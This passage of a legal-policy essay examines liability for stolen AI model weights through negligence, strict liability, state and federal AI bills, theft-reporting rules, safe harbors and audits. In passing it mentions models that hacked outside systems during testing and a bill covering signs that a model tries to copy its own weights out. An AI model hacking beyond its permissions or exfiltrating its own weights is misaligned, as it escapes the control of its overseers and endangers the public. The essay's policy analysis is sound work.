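Negligence law probably covers some thefts of weights already. Ramakrishnan imagines an insider who steals a poorly protected model and uses it to kill many people. Products liability would not apply because the developer never sold or distributed the model, but negligence would, because the general duty of reasonable care extends to conduct that enables someone else's crime. Courts sometimes make exceptions to this duty for crimes by third parties, but they often decline to when a criminal has stolen something dangerous from the defendant and the harm was severe and highly foreseeable.

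No court seems to have decided a case on stolen weights. The nearest precedent Ramakrishnan offers is a 2008 Florida decision, which held that an organization possessing anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it to commit murder. The analogy is good for a model that the developer's own tests have shown to be useful for making weapons, but weaker for a general-purpose model, which has far more harmless uses than anthrax.

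The developer might argue that it could not have foreseen the theft or what the thief did. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, by the legal researcher Abungu (2026), predicts a similar defense when autonomous AI agents injure people. Plaintiffs will describe the risk in general terms, while defendants will describe the exact chain of events and call it too novel to predict. Abungu proposes that courts deciding whether a duty exists should ask only whether the broad category of harm was foreseeable, such as physical injury through misuse. Under that test, a developer could hardly deny that theft was foreseeable once RAND had published 38 ways to steal model weights.

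Abungu's reason for the proposal is that developers choose to build agents whose behavior is hard to predict, in exchange for better performance, so it would be unfair to let them use that unpredictability as an excuse. This reasoning applies less easily to the theft of weights, because developers don't choose how inventive their attackers are. But they do choose how many people can reach the weights and how many copies exist, so the argument is stronger for thefts that those choices made easy.

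Proving causation would be harder. A victim would have to show that the attacker used the stolen model, and a thief who runs it privately leaves the developer no record of its use. Ramakrishnan notes that courts often relax the proof of causation when the evidence of negligence is strong. In a 1998 case, Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that if an act was negligent because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happened, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. This would help a plaintiff who could already link the attack to the stolen model, but not one who didn't know which model the attacker used.

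The kind of injury also matters, because negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a criminal used a stolen model to physically injure one person and defraud another of their savings, the first might have a claim and the second might not.

Section 5 fits less naturally because the FTC would have to persuade a court that strangers count as injured "consumers" and that a small chance of enormous harm is enough. The Eleventh Circuit doubted the second point in LabMD's case. A deception claim would be simpler if the developer had falsely told its customers that it protected its weights to a certain level.

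### Strict liability

Under negligence law, people harmed through the misuse of stolen weights get no compensation from a developer that took every reasonable precaution. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues for strict liability where a serious risk remains despite reasonable care. The law already applies strict liability to blasting with dynamite, because even a careful crew can't fully control where debris lands. Porcaro was writing about OpenAI models that had hacked into outside systems during testing, but the same reasoning fits the theft of a model that no developer can protect from the most capable states. Under strict liability, judges would not have to work out what reasonable care means in a fast-moving field, and developers would have to consider the cost of a theft before deciding to train a model.

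Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved this doctrine for activities that risk physical harm, not financial loss or data theft. Ramakrishnan adds that courts rarely apply it when the danger comes from someone else's misuse. He also objects that developers would pay for all the harm their models cause but capture only part of the benefit, so they might withhold useful abilities, such as answering medical questions. That objection is weaker for theft, because answering users' questions would not increase a developer's liability, though having a capable model that someone might steal still would.

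The problem of limited assets is harder to answer. In Ramakrishnan's example, the advanced safety program costs a strictly liable developer $40 million more than the basic one. It halves the developer's 1% chance of losing $5 billion, which reduces its expected loss by only $25 million. The developer would therefore stay with the basic program, even though the advanced one would prevent $1 billion of expected harm.

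## How AI laws and proposals word the duty, and ways to make it specific

Some AI bills require reasonable security for model weights, as data security law does for personal data. Others require developers to publish their own security practices and follow them. California's legislature passed a bill with a reasonableness duty in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have adopted since rely on published practices.

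### SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, came closest to applying the data security duty to weights. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and costing over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification. The duty would also have covered copies and modified versions under the developer's control.

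The bill required the protections to suit the risks, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". It defined an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that can combine hacking, physical intrusion and deception. State hacking groups clearly fit that description, so a developer could not have argued that it only had to protect against ordinary criminals. But the bill did not require developers to defeat every such attacker.

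SB 1047's security clause uses the phrase "administrative, technical, and physical," which also appears in federal security rules for health and financial data, but it doesn't cite those rules or any other data security law. The weight-security clauses in the Illinois act and the main federal proposals don't cite data security law either. Judges could still look to data security cases to interpret the phrase, but the legislature didn't instruct them to.

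SB 1047 partly addressed vagueness by making developers write their own rules. Each developer needed a written safety protocol with requirements specific enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether it had followed them. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, also lists a yearly independent audit starting in 2026. A judge could have compared the developer's conduct with its protocol fairly easily, but would still have needed experts to decide whether the protocol was good enough.

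The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed in June 2025 required large developers to implement a written protocol describing reasonable cybersecurity protections, including against sophisticated actors. The New York State Senate's bill text also required the protocol to be detailed enough for a third party to check compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027, and largely follows the law California had adopted in the meantime.

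### SB 53 and the Illinois act

That California law, SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, closely resembles it. Both apply their main duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, which describes how they manage catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how they secure "unreleased model weights" against both insiders and outsiders. The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework requirement starts a year later.

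Neither law sets a level of security that the practices must reach. Consider two developers under the Illinois act:

- One promises that two people will approve every transfer of its weights. An engineer moves a copy between two well-protected company servers without asking anyone. The developer has broken its framework, although its security may have been perfectly reasonable.
- The other promises "access controls suited to the risk" and lets 3,000 employees download its weights. A court applying a reasonableness duty would probably find this careless, but it is much less clear that the developer has broken its framework.

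A duty to follow published practices resembles Section 5's ban on deception. But a company can avoid most deception claims by promising very little, whereas a large frontier developer must publish something about how it secures its weights. The state also doesn't need to show that anyone relied on the developer's published framework, because failing to follow it is itself a violation.

Under the Illinois act, the developer decides how much to promise, which is a weakness. The act lacks SB 1047's requirement that an outsider be able to check compliance from the text. If a framework promises only "appropriate" controls, the Illinois attorney general could run into the same vagueness problem that defeated the FTC's order in LabMD. Developers also have a reason to stay vague, since each specific promise is another way to break the law. A developer can also change a promise it regrets, as long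 as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. In Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. Either penalty would have little effect on a developer's decision about whether to spend $100 million a year on better security.

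Negligence law could matter more. The Illinois act gives victims no right to sue under it, but it leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place. Someone injured through the use of a stolen model could still sue the developer for negligence, and cite the developer's framework as evidence of which precautions it considered practical.

### The federal proposals

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes it as a discussion draft, meant to gather comments before the sponsors formally introduced a bill. Like the state laws, the draft required large developers to publish and follow a framework that included security for "nonpublic" weights. "Nonpublic" is a little clearer than "unreleased"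 because it plainly covers a model that the public can use online while its weights stay secret.

The sponsors then moved part of the draft into a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). They introduced it as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on July 23, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). One cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors may have to reintroduce theirs.

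The FRONTIER Act would control the content of frameworks more than the state laws do. Within 180 days of enactment, a new Commerce Department official would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, covering each required topic, including the security of weights, and then review them at least once a year. This could make the duty specific without Congress writing a technical list. But "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks" might only require a framework to discuss encryption, without requiring the developer to use it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the rulemaking power as "narrow", so a regulator that demanded a particular security level could expect a lawsuit.

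The bill would also have outside organizations assess the largest developers against a benchmark called "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A model meets it if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The benchmark resembles Hand's cost-benefit test but compares total benefits with total risk, whereas the Sedona Conference's version of that test depends on whether one more precaution is worth its cost.

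The Sedona test and the bill's benchmark can give opposite results. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and $2 billion in catastrophic harm, and a $10 million control would halve the harm. The Sedona test requires the control because it would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, but the model meets the bill's benchmark without it. If instead the benefits are only $1 billion and nothing can reduce the $2 billion of expected harm, the model fails the benchmark even though the developer has taken every worthwhile precaution. For weights, the Sedona test is the better guide to how much security to buy, while the bill's benchmark is better suited to deciding whether to have the model at all.

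Developers that broke the bill's transparency and reporting rules would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A 100-day violation could cost $100 million, which is comparable to the price of serious security measures. The bill would also bar states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic AI risk. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act as targets of this ban. Generally applicable laws, probably including negligence, would still apply.

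### When a theft must be reported

The laws also differ on whether a developer has to tell the government that someone stole its weights. In Illinois, theft counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". SB 53 has the same condition, according to the copy of its definitions on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. A developer that discovered an intruder had copied its model would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident unless it led to death or injury. Even then, the developer might not know that the attacker had used its model.

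SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act instead covered a theft only if it had demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The theft of a model that could help build weapons would probably have met that test immediately. The FRONTIER Act requires neither injury nor proof of increased risk. Its definition includes any "unauthorized access" to a frontier model's weights, so it could cover an employee who accidentally opened a folder containing them. The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a separate bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers evidence that weights have been stolen or materially compromised, as well as signs that a model is trying to copy its own weights out.

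| Law or bill | Security requirement | When a developer must report stolen weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Reasonable protections, considering sophisticated attackers | If the theft demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Governor vetoed it in 2024 |
| RAISE Act, first version | A protocol describing reasonable protections | If the theft shows an increased risk of critical harm | Amended before taking effect |
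| SB 53 | A published framework that the developer must follow | If the theft results in death or bodily injury | In force since January 2026 |
| Illinois act | A published framework that the developer must follow | If the theft results in death or bodily injury | Takes effect in January 2027; framework due from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | A published framework that meets federal minimum requirements | In every case | Introduced in July 2026 |

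The injury condition in the state laws is a mistake. A government that learns of a theft early can warn likely targets and look for the thief, and other developers can check whether the same attacker has reached them. Requiring reports of all unauthorized access would produce some trivial reports, but a regulator could exempt access that the developer quickly contained and that left no copy outside its control.

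### Named minimums and safe harbors

The simplest way to make "reasonable" more specific is to name precautions that every company must take. In 2016 guidance, California's attorney general named the Center for Internet Security's 20 controls as a minimum and treated a failure to adopt all the relevant ones as a lack of reasonable security. The attorney general did not say that adopting all 20 would be enough.

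A minimum of this kind would suit the basic protections for weights that RAND's experts largely agreed on, such as physical login keys. The general duty would still govern harder cases, as it does for personal data in Massachusetts. Even a well-chosen minimum would need updating, because the documents it refers to can soon be superseded. The Center for Internet Security, for example, has since reorganized its 20 controls into 18.

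Ohio's 2018 Data Protection Act gives a company sued over a breach of personal data a defense if its written security program "reasonably conforms" to a listed framework, such as the Center for Internet Security's controls or certain federal standards. If the publisher revises the framework, the company has a year to conform to the new version. A company that chooses not to follow a framework loses only the defense. The test still uses the word "reasonably", but a court can compare the program with a specific document.

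A safe harbor for weights would be harder to design because the legislature would have to choose the level of protection that earns it. If it chose SL3, a developer could stop there and owe nothing when a foreign government stole a dangerous model, but perhaps nobody would qualify at SL5. One compromise would be to protect a developer at SL3 only if the thief used methods more advanced than SL3 should stop. Developers would then still have some reason to close forgotten accounts, but the court would have to reconstruct the attack, and a skilled thief may leave little evidence.

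### Matching security to capability

A law could instead require a higher security level as models become more dangerous. Some developers' policies already take this approach. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended security roughly in line with SL2 for models that could substantially help someone build a mass-casualty weapon, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. This approach avoids imposing the cost of SL4 on a model that would do little harm if stolen.

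But this approach depends on two measurements, and the developer would have an interest in the results of both. First, tests would have to show what the model can do, and a developer facing an expensive upgrade might not test thoroughly for dangerous abilities. Second, someone would have to decide whether the developer had reached the required security level. For SL4, a judge cannot observe whether a system would stop a hundred specialists working for a year. A usable rule would need to list the security measures for each level and let a regulator update them.

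Developers' published commitments could also help a court apply a general duty. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stronger protections for the model's weights, including two-person approval for access to them and limits on how fast data could leave the servers that held them. A plaintiff suing another developer could use that announcement to show that such measures were available and practical. One company's practice is not enough to establish an industry custom, but there are so few frontier developers that the same measure might become one if three or four adopted it.

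The same commitments could help a defendant. Anthropic's new protections were meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and shortly before the release the company had narrowed its standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. If competitors excluded them too, a developer whose weights were stolen by such an insider could argue that it had followed industry custom, though that would not be a complete defense. Google DeepMind also warned in its framework that its adoption of the recommended measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, which is a good reason not to treat custom as decisive.

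### Audits

RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025) used case studies and 17 interviews to examine how other industries regulate security. It compared prescriptive regimes, which specify what organizations must do, with flexible ones, which let them choose. The trade-off between the two is much like the one between rules and standards.

The RAND report's most useful evidence for AI concerns self-assessment. Health care organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and defense contractors had largely judged their own compliance, and later audits found widespread gaps in both groups. Both had legal duties, and the contractors also had a large customer to lose, so it would be optimistic to expect frontier developers to assess themselves much more strictly. RAND conceded that it could not tell from the available data which type of regime produces the best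 security, so the audits are better evidence for outside checks than for prescriptive rules.

Illinois has gone further than the other states by requiring independent audits, which IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies as its bill's main distinguishing feature. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the act's framework and transparency requirements. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on site and forbid it to take notes, because a detailed account of how a company guards its weights would be very useful to a thief.

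Still, the Illinois audit mainly checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. The FRONTIER Act would require similar compliance audits of developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a government-licensed organization to judge whether their frameworks and precautions were adequate.

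An adequacy assessment comes closer to enforcing a duty of reasonable security, and it happens before a theft. The developer would choose and pay the assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. To discourage this, the bill would revoke an assessor's license if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. For weights, that threat would work only if someone discovered the inadequate protection, so the regulator would also need to commission surprise break-in tests of developers that had passed.
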